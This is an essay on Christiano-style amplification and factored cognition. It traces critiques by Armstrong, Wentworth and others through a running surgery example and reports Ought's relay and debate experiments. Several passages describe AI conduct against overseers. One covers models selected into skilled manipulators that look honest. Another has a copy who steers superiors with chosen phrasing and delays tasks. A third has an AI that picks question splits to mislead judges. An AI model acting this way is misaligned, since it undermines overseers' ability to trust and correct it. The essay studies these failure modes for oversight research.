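Wording has this effect because people's preferences are incomplete and partly contradictory. Hannah wants to be sensible about money, but she also believes that some things shouldn't have a price. When the two conflict, whichever copy is handling the question has to choose. Armstrong expected such choices to follow no principle. Whole areas of value might be lost because the person chose not to endorse them, as when a religious fanatic declines to endorse doubt, or because she forgot them at the key moment. Someone who endorses friendship without describing it in enough detail might get an empty ritual instead. In the surgery tree, one copy may put saving money first while another, two branches away, decides the opposite. Hannah, at the root, sees only the resulting figures, so she never learns that anyone made these choices.

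Hannah would settle some of these conflicts arbitrarily even if she had a month to think, so delegation isn't the only cause. Where she could as easily have gone either way, the tree's choice is no worse than hers. But she could change her mind during that month, while a copy's choice becomes final when her hour is up, and the copies above build on it.

Armstrong listed six problems that someone would have to solve before the scheme could work. They include defining an informative summary, turning half-formed preferences into a single goal, and keeping that goal stable when a better understanding of the world changes what its terms mean. He saw no reason to expect that a framework would solve these problems without addressing them.

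### Selection for persuasive answers

Armstrong also described how agents with aims of their own could emerge from training not meant to produce them. Suppose Hannah has several copies of a model work on a plan and stops as soon as she sees a plan she likes. The next model learns to imitate this process, so it learns to produce acceptable plans quickly. Armstrong guessed that after a few more rounds, the models would be extremely good at manipulating her, and she would have only those models to help her notice the manipulation.

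This could happen quickly. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's answers are more persuasive than they deserve to be, and that Hannah accepts 90 percent of those but only 30 percent of the rest. Nearly 14 percent of the answers she accepts are then overly persuasive. If each new model produces answers in the proportion she last accepted, and she judges them as before, the share rises to 32 percent, then 59 percent, then 81 percent after four rounds. Screening for dishonest answers wouldn't necessarily stop this, because answers that merely look honest could also pass. Armstrong remarked that a corrupted model may more easily appear "more saintly than the saints" than an honest one.

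This mechanism requires repeated training. In a tree of actual people, nobody's habits change from one question to the next, so persuasive answers don't become more common over time. Hannah might still choose the more persuasive of two answers on any one occasion.

A copy can also deliberately cause trouble with good intentions. Armstrong imagined himself low in the hierarchy, satisfied with how he has resolved his own conflicting values but doubtful of the people above him, who have more power and might miss the nuances of his task. He might use his assistants to find the phrase that would persuade his superiors, to decide which tasks to delay, and to reconstruct the overall plan from the details of his own part. He could test the phrase on himself. He thought this might even be the right thing to do, depending on what he believed about the whole scheme.

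In Hannah's tree, a copy who has read a patient's account of years of eye pain may suspect that the copy above her will skim the report, so she puts the worst case first and the average in the last line. Every sentence is true, and she knows this order will sway the reader because it would sway her. A model trained on reports like this would learn to do the same.

Armstrong concluded that training of this kind takes "a random walk in the space of minds". Each step meets some local standard, such as producing a plan that Hannah likes, but nobody can compare the latest model with the intended destination because nobody has described one. The phrase understates the problem in one respect. Random steps partly cancel out, so a hundred of them typically leave the walker only about ten steps from the start. If each step also drifts in one direction by a fifth of its length, the drift alone carries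 her twenty steps. The mechanisms Armstrong describes, selection for persuasiveness and biases shared by all the summarizers, would cause this kind of drift. Christiano hopes that corrigibility reinforces itself, which would mean that something pulls the process back each time it strays. Neither he nor Armstrong had evidence on which tendency is stronger.

### Trying to help without knowing everything

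The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's essay, replied that Christiano was relying on corrigibility, so the assistants need only try to help the user and keep her in control. He acknowledged that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values, and that his argument fails if the assistants learn from a fanatic. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly failed to get a strong form of corrigibility to work, and that corrigibility did not solve the inconsistency of human values. Christiano did not see why inconsistency in particular was a problem.

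A copy who sincerely wanted to keep Hannah in control would not bury the average in the last line. But she would still have to decide which of two true sentences about the risk to put first, and she could mean well without knowing which choice is neutral.

Another commenter, who was working with Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, agreed that building the system out of humans guarantees nothing, but he saw a different advantage. A tree breaks the work into small tasks that people can understand, so researchers could inspect them, isolate the moral questions and examine those with special care. This might well expose a fanatic, but it would probably miss the copy who put a price on Hannah's dislike of glasses, because nobody looking for moral questions would pick out an estimate of annual cost.

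Armstrong was least sure of his fourth criticism, that the scheme would be unnecessary once someone had solved all these problems. He could imagine that a human helped by the tenth model would be better than any unaided person at working out how to extract human preferences. If people used that help to design a friendly AI, and took care never to go beyond the tenth model, he would count it as a success of sorts. The commenter from Ought said this was one of the main ideas there. This plan is much more modest than the deep trees Armstrong was attacking. But ten rounds may still be too many, since he expected selection for acceptable answers to produce skilled manipulators after about four.

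### Links to the parent question

In 2021, two other alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Joe Collman, argued over whether better communication could restore the missing context. Wentworth had called HCH an infinite bureaucracy that would fail for the same reasons as real ones. Chris Leong objected that subordinates in a bureaucracy do as they are told, whereas in HCH the copy who asked the question weighs the answers and decides for herself. Wentworth replied that real subordinates have a lot of discretion, because no boss can give instructions that cover every odd case. He added that information also flows upward in real organizations. Government intelligence services, for example, exist to inform the person at the top, and he saw no sign that they work better than other bureaucracies.

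Collman granted most of this but thought it showed only that HCH would be inefficient. He argued that the copies share the same unselfish values, and that a tree with no limit on its size can devote 99 percent of its effort to checking. In his version, the root sends the original question unaltered to many teams, who try different approaches and criticize one another. Every copy gets a pointer she can follow to the question above hers, and asks explicitly about ambiguity at each step. Several copies do the same work in case one misunderstands.

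A copy can easily follow pointers up the tree. In the tree of 3,280 nodes from the earlier example, a copy on the bottom level has only seven questions above her. She can read them in a few minutes and learn why someone wants to know which week costs the least. But they don't include the ban on swimming, which a copy in a different branch found. To be sure of finding facts like that, she would have to search the other 3,272 nodes, some of which may not have an answer yet because all the copies are working at once. Upward references therefore fix most cases in which a copy doesn't know the purpose of her question, but the copies above her have to catch conflicts between branches.

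Asking about ambiguity helps only if a copy suspects that her question is ambiguous. Redundancy and voting don't help when every copy of Hannah misreads the question in the same way.

Wentworth's main counter-reply was that if the root fails to convey what she wants to the copies one level down, they have "no error-correction mechanism", because only she knows what she meant. Passing the question on unaltered doesn't avoid this, since the English sentence already expresses what she wants imperfectly. He pointed to software engineering, where a team can solve the wrong problem even when the boss has explained the entire problem without dividing it.

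This is somewhat overstated for copies of one person. They know her idioms and her history, so they should misread her less often than employees would, although people do sometimes misread their own old notes. The root also reads the answer that comes back and can ask again. When Hannah asked what the operation would cost and got only the clinic's fee, she could see something was missing. But she can't catch the mistake if the answer to the wrong question looks just like an answer to the right one.

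Wentworth had another argument, which would apply even if communication were perfect. If Hannah can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, she probably can't tell who is able to judge experts either, and a copy of her would have the same weakness. He also noticed that defenders of HCH answer each objection by saying that the humans can just do some sensible thing. The list of sensible things gets long, and the scheme relies on people remembering all of them.

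Collman accepted that there is such a list, and said humans are in the system because nobody can write it out in advance. He was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and its own HCH would find what it needed, but less sure about actual training schemes, where such elaborate arrangements aren't practical. Wentworth replied that a team that doesn't already know the right questions can't tell from watching the tree whether it is asking them. He admitted that the same is true of anyone's own thinking, so he preferred to simulate people working on a problem much as they do now, but for longer, which should do at least as well as they would. On this view, each departure from that way of working needs its own justification, and dividing the work among short-lived copies is a large departure.

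### When a problem will not come apart

Wentworth extended this into a general case against problem factorization, the strategy of splitting a hard problem into parts that people can solve separately. His central claim is that good ways to split a problem are rare. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he introduces the idea with the design writer Don Norman's story about his refrigerator. It had separate controls for the freezer and the fresh food but only one thermostat and one cooling unit, so moving either control changed both temperatures. Dividing Hannah's decision into risk, cost and glasses looks just as natural, but how much risk she will accept depends on how much she minds her glasses.

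Wentworth granted that people divide some work very well, as on production lines and in competitive markets with many interchangeable products. But an alignment strategy built on factorization has to divide nearly every problem it meets, and then the sub-problems, and a single one that can't be divided may make the whole effort fail. In the tree of 3,280 nodes, 1,093 copies delegate. If one question in a hundred can't be usefully split, the chance that none of them receives such a question is about 1 in 59,000. The tree won't necessarily fail each time, since a copy may recognize that her question can't be split and answer it herself, but she has only her hour to do so.

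Wei Dai doubted that human institutions are good evidence about HCH. People in organizations have different interests, and they are expensive, so organizations limit how many coordinators they use. Copies of one person have the same interests, and in theory HCH can use an unlimited number of them. Dai noted that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to conflicts of interest, and asked why much of it should remain without those conflicts.

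Wentworth replied that the difficulty lies mainly in passing on information. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter agreed, describing a shared house during the pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating which outings were acceptable. They eventually agreed to charge one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The residents already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge still saved a lot of negotiation because each person could see from it how much an outing's risk mattered to the others.

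The story supports Wentworth's point, but it also shows how such a shortcut can go wrong in Hannah's tree. A price coordinates people well when one number captures what matters. The copy who estimated what Hannah would pay to be rid of her glasses also used a price, but no one could tell from that number what it left out.

Other commenters answered that adding people to a project brings diminishing returns rather than none, and that groups regularly do things no individual could. Companies do, but their members keep their jobs for years and talk to one another all day, which makes them closer to strong HCH than to the weak version. When someone suggested imagining a tree of John Wentworths, Wentworth expected them to politely refuse to work that way. He thought they would do better as a society of small teams with forums and bounties. He also distrusted his own feeling that copies of himself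 would avoid the usual failures, since he thought most people feel that way about themselves and most are wrong.

### Copies that can read everything

Armstrong wrote when language models could read only a few pages at a time. Developers now sell models that accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If each question and its answer together took 200 words, the record of the 3,280-node tree would be 656,000 words long, and a single copy could read all of it. The tree of 1.1 billion copies that cousin_it proposed would produce about 300,000 times as much text as such a model can read.

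For small trees, then, giving every copy the full context is no longer absurd, and the copies can still divide the labor. A copy who has read the whole record still spends her effort on one part of the problem, like a scientist who reads widely and runs one experiment. She can find the advice about swimming if the other copy has already written it down. Whether models make good use of everything they can read is a separate question. Experiments have since measured how much worse AI systems and people do when they work on parts of a task.

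Longer contexts help much less with the rest of Armstrong's argument. A copy can only read what someone has written, and Hannah's dread of losing her sight never appeared in any answer. Once the record is too long for a person to read, the root still has to rely on summaries, even if her copies can read all of it. Longer contexts also help a copy who distrusts the root. Armstrong imagined her having to reconstruct the whole plan from the details of her own task before she could influence it, but with the full record she can skip that step.

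## Whether short-lived copies can pass a mistaken argument to one another

A copy who can read the whole record will find useful advice, but also every bad argument the other copies have written down. Even in weak HCH, she reads the question she receives and the answers to the questions she sends, so something another copy wrote could change her values within her hour, and she could pass it on. Christiano's virus is an extreme case. A more ordinary one is a sincere argument that is wrong but convincing, and that whoever believes it wants to share.

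### An argument by induction

In an online discussion of Christiano's work, a supporter of his approach sketched an argument that this needn't happen. The supporter wanted a positive reason for confidence, and found it unsatisfying to list possible failures until nobody could think of another. The argument is about a process much like HCH, in which one person spends an hour on each question and splits it into smaller ones.

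If Hannah is the person being copied, a question counts as corrupting when an hour's work on it is likely to change her values significantly. The induction starts from the assumption that ordinary questions, meaning any that could reach the system from the outside world, are almost never corrupting. The supporter guessed that almost no single page of ordinary text could corrupt anyone in an hour. The inductive step is that a copy working on a harmless question won't deliberately turn it into a corrupting one, because that would take a lot of work and she would want to do it only if something had already corrupted her. A corrupting question might still arise by chance, so the designers run the process several times with different random variation and combine the results by vote. If all of this holds, every question in the tree is harmless, however deep the tree is, and no copy's values change.

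The base case assumes that the questions that arrive are ordinary, so nobody has to recognize an ordinary question. The argument seems clearly right for some subjects, such as Go. No Go problem changes anyone's values, and splitting one only produces more Go problems.

The one-hour limit also matters because someone who reads thousands of pages over ten years may change a great deal, even if no single page has much effect. Each copy starts again with Hannah's original values, so small influences can add up only in what the copies write, not inside any one copy.

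"Almost no" has to mean a very small fraction. If one ordinary page in a million were corrupting and each copy read one page, the tree of 3,280 nodes would contain a corrupted copy in about one run in 300, and the tree of 1.1 billion would contain about 1,100 in each run. The sketch also covers only the questions that copies pass down. Copies read answers too, so the same claim would have to hold for every answer.

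The supporter's one assumption about the outside world was that it contains no other powerful reasoners. If it did contain them, they could write a page that corrupts its reader, and the base case would be false.

### Text that is no longer ordinary

A critic replied that this assumption is too weak, because someone might be able to write such a page without a powerful reasoner, using only a rough model of Hannah and a simple search. If one page in a million would corrupt her, she could read ordinary pages all her life and probably never see one. But someone who tries ten million pages on a model of her, even a model that misjudges half of them, should still find several. To rule this out, the people running the tree would need a much larger lead over everyone else than the supporter had in mind, and the critic saw no way to know how large.

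The second objection is that the copies can pass mistaken arguments to one another. To match what Hannah could work out in days or years, copies who live for an hour have to pass on what they learn. One of them might have a mistaken philosophical insight that changes her values, and send it to the others. The inductive step excludes only copies who do harm on purpose, and this copy shares the insight because she thinks the others need it.

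Suppose a copy working on the glasses question concludes that dread is never a reason for anything, because a feeling about an event doesn't make the event more likely. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the copy above her accepts the argument, she will leave dread out of her own reasoning and any question she sends out afterwards. Copies elsewhere in that branch then start work with one of Hannah's values missing. In strong HCH, the first copy could write the argument into the shared memory, where all the others would find it.

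The critic's last objection was that the tree's own output isn't ordinary text. The base case covers the first question anyone asks, but the second may depend on the first answer. To keep the guarantee, the people running the tree would have to stop all information from passing between the first answer and the second question, or show that the tree, together with every part of society its answers pass through, is harmless. Otherwise someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions, such as which worries keep patients awake, what reassures them and how Hannah's oldest friend writes letters, and combine the answers into a page that no ordinary source would have produced.

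The supporter called the objections reasonable but had no good response to them, and thought the last was the most serious for the structure of the argument. The critic added that anyone who wants to prove something about a system that encounters philosophical arguments would first need to know what makes philosophical reasoning good, a subject the critic called metaphilosophy. This knowledge might be a set of instructions that people could safely follow, or a formal language for expressing philosophical disputes. The critic was not optimistic about either.

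Christiano had proposed limiting how much each copy reads, so that a corrupting text wouldn't fit into what she sees. Another participant pointed out that the system's output could still be corrupted even if this protected every copy. Simple workers who pass messages can in principle carry out any computation, including one that a hostile input describes. Return-oriented programming, an attack in computer security, similarly builds a harmful program out of short pieces of legitimate code already on the victim's machine. A hostile question might direct thousands of uncorrupted copies so that their combined output is corrupt. Limiting what each copy reads could even make this harder to notice, since none of them would see enough to become suspicious.

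### Why more voters don't remove a tendency

The sketch relies on voting to remove corruption that arises by chance. The critic pointed out that voting doesn't help if the person tends to accept a certain wrong line of argument, either by nature or because of the strange situation. For example, a copy who knows she will cease to exist within the hour might give too little weight to anything far in the future, and every other copy would be in the same position.

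Averaging the estimates of many copies reduces their random variation but not an error they share. Suppose Hannah always underestimates how long she needs to recover from anything. She would need six days after the operation, but her copies guess three on average, and their guesses typically vary by two days either way. If someone averages a hundred independent guesses, the variation shrinks to a fifth of a day, because it falls with the square root of the number of guesses. The average is still three days, so a larger panel makes the wrong answer look more precise.

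A larger panel can make yes-or-no judgments less reliable. The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 showing that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. If each is wrong more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. When an argument wrongly persuades 60 percent of Hannah's copies, a panel of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time, a panel of nine about 73 percent, and a panel of 99 about 98 percent.

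The effect compounds in a tree. Suppose each copy has one chance in a thousand of coming up with such an argument, and each parent who receives it has a 60 percent chance of accepting it and passing it on. If each copy has three children and there are seven levels below the root, the formula from the discussion of failure rates gives a 12 percent chance that the root believes the argument. If three voters decide at every step whether to accept an argument from below, the chance rises to 19 percent, and with nine voters it rises to 35 percent.

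When each copy has a 40 percent chance of accepting the argument, voting has the opposite effect. With a single parent, the argument would still spread, because three sub-answers times 0.4 is 1.2, above the threshold of 1. A panel of nine accepts it only about 27 percent of the time, which lowers the product to 0.8, so the argument dies out. The same panel therefore stops one mistake and spreads another, and the result of the vote doesn't show which has happened.

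Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to get more information from the voters. Most people they asked thought that the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. They also asked everyone to predict how others would answer, and chose whichever answer was more popular than people had predicted. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority because they also know that many others get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia don't expect this.

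Hannah could try this with the argument about dread. Suppose the 60 percent of copies who accept it expect 90 percent to agree, while the 40 percent who reject it expect 75 percent to accept it. The average prediction is then 84 percent acceptance and 16 percent rejection. Since 40 percent actually reject the argument, far more than predicted, the method rejects it even though most copies believe it. Copies of one person should be good at predicting one another, but the method also needs a minority who see the mistake and understand why it is tempting. If every copy makes the same error, there is no such minority, and the method does no better than a vote.

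### Messages that drift toward what the reader expects

A copy can also lose a finding without meeting any bad argument. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analyzed this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), using a chain of learners in which each one forms a belief from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. Every learner combines new evidence with prior expectations using Bayes' rule, and adopts each belief with the probability the rule gives it.

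Let p(h) be the learners' prior expectation that belief h is true, p(d|h) the chance that someone who believes h sends message d, and p(h|d) the chance that a learner who receives d comes to believe h. If π(h) is the probability that one learner believes h, the probability that the next believes h′ is

Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) π(h).

When π equals the prior p, the inner sum is the overall probability of the message d, and the whole expression reduces to p(h′). The distribution over hypotheses therefore stays the same from one learner to the next. Under mild conditions, the chain also converges to the prior from any other starting distribution, so in the long run the learners' hypotheses depend on their prior and not on what the first learner saw.

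This can happen quickly. Suppose a medical paper shows that people with eyes like Hannah's face an unusually high risk, which she would have thought 20 percent likely before reading it. The first copy receives a one-line note with a 90 percent chance of stating the result correctly. She weighs it against what she expected, settles on a belief and writes an equally error-prone note for the next copy. The first copy believes in the high risk 63 percent of the time, the third 32 percent, and the seventh 21 percent. If the paper had found no special risk, the seventh copy would still have believed in one about 20 percent of the time. Her belief is therefore almost no evidence of what the paper found, although every copy reasoned correctly from the note she had.

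Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always adopt the most probable belief. In Hannah's case, if the notes are right nine times in ten, each copy believes whatever her note says, and the chance that a copy believes the finding falls toward even odds as mistakes accumulate. If they are right only seven times in ten, each copy keeps her original expectation whatever her note says, so the finding is lost at the first copy.

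A tree differs from such a chain because the copy who asked a question still has it when the answer comes back, so she can notice an answer that doesn't fit. This protects the purpose of each question one level at a time, but it protects evidence much less, since perhaps only a copy on the bottom level has read the paper. The finding is rewritten seven times between her and the root, and no copy in between can tell from her own question that a "high" has become a "normal". Copies could avoid most of this loss by quoting the decisive sentence word for word or attaching a pointer to the paper. If the root reads a note written directly from the paper, she believes the finding 63 percent of the time instead of 21 percent.

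Experiments on people show the same drift toward what learners already expect. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) taught people how the length of one bar on a screen predicted the length of another, then had them predict new cases. Each person's predictions became the next person's lessons, forming a chain. Some chains began with a rising line and others with a falling line, a curve or random pairs, but most ended with the rising line, the relationship people find easiest to learn.

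*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), by Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, reports an experiment that comes closer to Hannah's problem. Groups of ten people passed information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along a chain. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and messages in different chains grew less alike. People's impression of how dangerous triclosan was survived better than the facts, because they adjusted the messages to fit what they already thought. In the researchers' simulations, small biases became more extreme with repetition, even when the first message contradicted them.

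The participants were different people with different preconceptions, which would help explain why their chains diverged. Hannah's copies all share her preconceptions, so separate branches would probably drift in the same direction. The root would then receive several reports that agree and could easily take their agreement as confirmation.

### Questions that people reliably get wrong

The same difficulty affects any scheme in which people judge an AI system's work by answering small questions about it. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, addressed it in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The word "dodging" suggests keeping the questions that people reliably misjudge from deciding the outcome, rather than trying to outvote the errors.

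Suppose most copies of Hannah would answer 2 percent of all questions wrongly, however careful they were, and that splitting a problem produces ten questions, any of which can ruin the result. A single split avoids all the bad questions 82 percent of the time and fails the other 18 percent. Having more copies vote on the same ten questions won't lower that failure rate. If Hannah instead splits the problem in three different ways and takes the majority result, the rate falls to about 9 percent, provided the bad questions in one split are unrelated to those in another. That is doubtful for the surgery question, because however she divides it, one of the questions will probably involve weighing a small chance of blindness, which she may misjudge every time.

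The arithmetic also assumes that nobody chooses the questions to mislead her. An AI system that gains from a wrong verdict can look for a split in which the whole case rests on one of the bad 2 percent. The risk then depends on how easily the system can find one, not on how rare they are, as with the corrupting pages.

How serious this is depends partly on whether the copies can test their conclusions. In an older online debate about whether AI could speed up philosophy, one participant noted that engineers can test a design to see whether it fails, while philosophers have nothing comparable. If the copies share a bad habit of thought, experiments can still help them design a better lens, but they have only their own opinions to go by when deciding how much Hannah's dread should count.

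Some commenters in related discussions thought that people who reason explicitly can often tell when they are out of their depth, so they needn't trust a quick judgment about an unfamiliar case. If so, a copy could answer that she doesn't know, and the copy above her could give that answer less weight. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. He argued that if someone's theory of society requires her to kill a class of people, she will instinctively feel that the theory is wrong, and he regarded this reaction as the real safety check.

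A tree makes that check harder to apply. Hannah's gut reacts to conclusions, and a copy who receives one intermediate step usually doesn't see where it leads. The principle that dread is never a reason sounds harmless in an answer about glasses, unless the reader knows that it will persuade her to accept a risk of going blind. The root does see the conclusion, so her instinct can still work, but she receives the reasoning behind it as a few confident summaries that she has no time to check.

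### Drift or a change of mind

An argument can change Hannah's values without doing harm. A copy of her might realize that she dislikes her glasses mostly because children teased her about them when she was nine, and stop minding them. Hannah might welcome this and wish she had seen it years ago. A process that prevented every change to her values would also prevent her from learning things like this about herself.

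She can't settle the matter by asking whether the changed copy approves, because a copy who has accepted that dread is no reason for anything will approve of having accepted it. Asking Hannah as she was before the change is not much better, because people often reject an improvement until they understand the case for it. A reply under *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* argues that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. One optimist in the wider debate pointed to the moral progress of recent centuries, but admitted that if something had corrupted our ancestors' values along the way, we would not see it as corruption.

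The reply also explains why a baseline is hard to find. Once people live alongside AI systems, the systems will influence their values in many ways, and it will become increasingly hard to work out what they would have valued otherwise. Hannah's case is easier because her tree answers one question at a time, so she can at least imagine deciding without it.

Value distortion is a departure from that imagined decision, but she might decide differently from one occasion to the next, so the comparison has to cover a range of outcomes. A related proposal is to define good reasoning by the conclusions people would reach if they could deliberate in a safe and supportive environment, and then check whether a practical method produces a similar spread of conclusions. Suppose Hannah would decide to ignore her dread in 30 out of 100 imagined months of careful thought. If the tree ignores it in 32 runs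 out of 100, delegation has changed very little. If the tree ignores it in 70, delegation has caused most of those decisions, even if each run contains an argument that sounds good to her.

By this standard, a mistake Hannah would also have made on her own is not distortion. One of the optimists defended AI assistance with a similar point, asking whether a question that corrupts a person would also have corrupted her if she had thought of it herself. It might have, but she would think of only a few such questions in a month, whereas a tree can put thousands to her copies and circulate the most convincing answer. Excusing every mistake she could have made alone would therefore be too lenient, and the standard has to account for how often she would have made each one.

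She could run a rougher test without any imagined months, by asking some copies to make the best case for ignoring her dread and others to make the best case against ignoring it, then showing each case to copies who haven't read the other. If both cases persuade nearly everyone who reads them, their persuasiveness has little to do with which is right, and she shouldn't let either decide for her. If only one persuades, she has slightly better grounds for accepting it, although the result would be the same if the copies shared a weakness for that kind of argument.

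The title of a Wei Dai post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, raises the question of whether human values recover after being disturbed, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. If Hannah's values recover this way, a copy who accepts a bad argument about dread will soon feel that something is wrong and correct herself. But that takes time, perhaps a bad night or a talk with a friend who has had the operation, and a copy has only the rest of her hour.

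## Two experiments in which people saw only part of a task

When a copy's hour runs out, only what she wrote down remains. Researchers can study how much is lost at that point without copying anyone, by giving people a few minutes or a small fragment of a task and seeing what the group achieves. The nonprofit Ought tried both between 2018 and 2020. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents the nonprofit's starting point as a tree much like Hannah's, in which each copy has 15 minutes and a computer and can give up to 100 tasks to further copies. A copy working alone could look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but she couldn't learn enough about an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question in it.

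The researchers wanted to know which tasks such a tree could and couldn't do. They used the term "factored cognition" for any method that splits difficult thinking into small, mostly independent tasks for people who don't see the whole. Even two levels of the imagined tree would need 10,101 people, so the experiments had to start much smaller.

### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's coauthors on the 2018 puzzle experiments, had proposed a game called relay programming. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email the second player will get. Shlegeris imagined players leaving one another a stack of small tasks. One player might investigate an approach and summarize how promising it looked, and a later player would read several such summaries and pick an approach. He expected the slowdown from working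 this way to depend on the task. He thought he could build a website's interface in ten-minute pieces in less than twice the usual time, because the steps come in an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French that way without translation tools.

Ben Goldhaber ran the game from September to November 2018, with help from Owain Evans and others at Ought. The players worked on Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles whose website checks the answers. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then someone who had seen none of the work took over.

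The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 puzzles and solved four. The organizers thought a single player would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a puzzle, and the relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each. But one puzzle got 41 turns and 15 never got more than about five, so many puzzles may have gone unsolved only because too few people took a turn.

Players quickly built on each other's work and solved a puzzle called Prize Strings. Seven people made good progress on another puzzle but didn't finish it. Players' answer to a third, after 13 turns, was wrong by only 0.00000001.

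The notes also became a problem. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten minutes. This is hard to avoid in a long chain. Suppose every player adds half a page, and a page takes a minute to read. The first player has ten minutes to work on the puzzle, the eleventh has five, and the twenty-first has none. Unless someone shortens the notes, the whole chain gets a little over 100 minutes of work on the puzzle, however many more players join.

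The players noticed this and adapted. They put labels in square brackets and struck out dead ends so the next person could see what to skip. On one puzzle, some players spent their turns tidying the document and writing down next steps. In at least one document, players proposed reserving some turns for this.

The player who faced the ten-page document made the most progress when someone had left a definite next step. One puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. The researchers called this a self-contained task. Other steps were not self-contained. Finding a mistake in a program, for instance, often requires understanding both the program and the puzzle.

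The 41 players in the longest chain ran into this difficulty. Their puzzle, Pandigital Step Numbers, asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ use every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighboring digits that differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits each number had used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress over nearly seven hours of turns, but the faulty line was still there at the end and probably contributed to their failure. The program was so large and complicated that it was hard for anyone to find the mistake in a ten-minute turn.

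A small test on ten-digit numbers might have exposed the mistake. Only one of them, 9876543210, meets the conditions, and its only 9 is the first digit, so a program with this mistake should miss it and report zero instead of one. Ought listed tests of this kind among the three strategies that had seemed to help. The other two were planning the next player's turn and keeping a list of tasks that marks which ones are ready to do.

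Many players missed the same fault, though each of them could have found it. If it was in the code for 30 turns and each player had a one in ten chance of spotting it, it would have survived only about 4 percent of the time, so the real chance per player was probably lower. The recovery term in the earlier calculations, the chance that someone corrects a wrong intermediate result, can be very small even when skilled programmers are looking at the error.

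Wentworth took the result as further evidence that people are bad at dividing up problems, but the experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Goldhaber and Evans said that relay was "probably" less efficient than working alone, but that they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Most players took only a few turns, and players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible and started making things easier for the next person. Some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either. Goldhaber later said that he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame.

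The relay also differs from weak HCH in that each player saw the original puzzle and had access to everything written so far, though they ran out of time to read it. That access is closer to the shared memory of strong HCH, and it probably helped the players.

### From dividing the work to dividing the check

Over the same months, Ought tested real trees, using a web application called Mosaic. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In most sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and each participant had about 90 seconds per piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

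The organizers learned that a tight time limit makes people frantic, so they began to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters in each direction. They also added participants called oracles, who had read everything and could answer the routine sub-questions directly, so that the others could work on the questions where splitting might fail. In December 2018, they concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that they had probably not reached the hard part yet.

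Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the group changed direction in March of that year. Participants had been splitting up tasks to complete them, and would now split up the work of checking someone else's answer. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant would choose the better of two proposed lists. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. It also gives a developer a signal for training a model by reward, and people don't have to use decomposition to rebuild an answer that an expert or a trained model can already give. The change was also practical, because completing any interesting task by splitting it up took enormous trees.

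Checking also required large trees. In the new game, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the author thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each defended an answer, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question became another game with a new judge. One such tree ran for more than two months, with 22 participants completing 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, without producing an answer.

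The researchers had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but most of those that emerged were too specific to the rules and to music reviews. However well they trained people, someone would occasionally misread a text and let the dishonest expert win. They concluded that several people should do each piece of work, with some voting rule to combine their answers. They decided to design the strategies themselves and test them on very small trees first.

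### One step of an argument at a time

The film-review experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, was one of these smaller tests. Participants did not have to ask questions or decide how to divide the task. The experts were people who had read the whole of a randomly chosen review by Roger Ebert. One expert wrote a claim about the review that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added short quotations from the review that might undermine the argument.

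The researchers called the result a claim tree and made three versions of each. The depth-0 version contained only the claim. At depth 1, quotations supported the claim directly. At depth 2, several smaller claims supported the main one, and quotations supported each smaller claim. A judge saw only one step of a tree and gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent. For the top step of a depth-2 tree, the judge assumed that the smaller claims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. For a lower step, the judge saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true.

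At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their answers by taking a percentile. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent, so a low percentile gives more weight to the doubters. A step passed if the combined number was above some cutoff, and the argument counted as sound only if every step passed.

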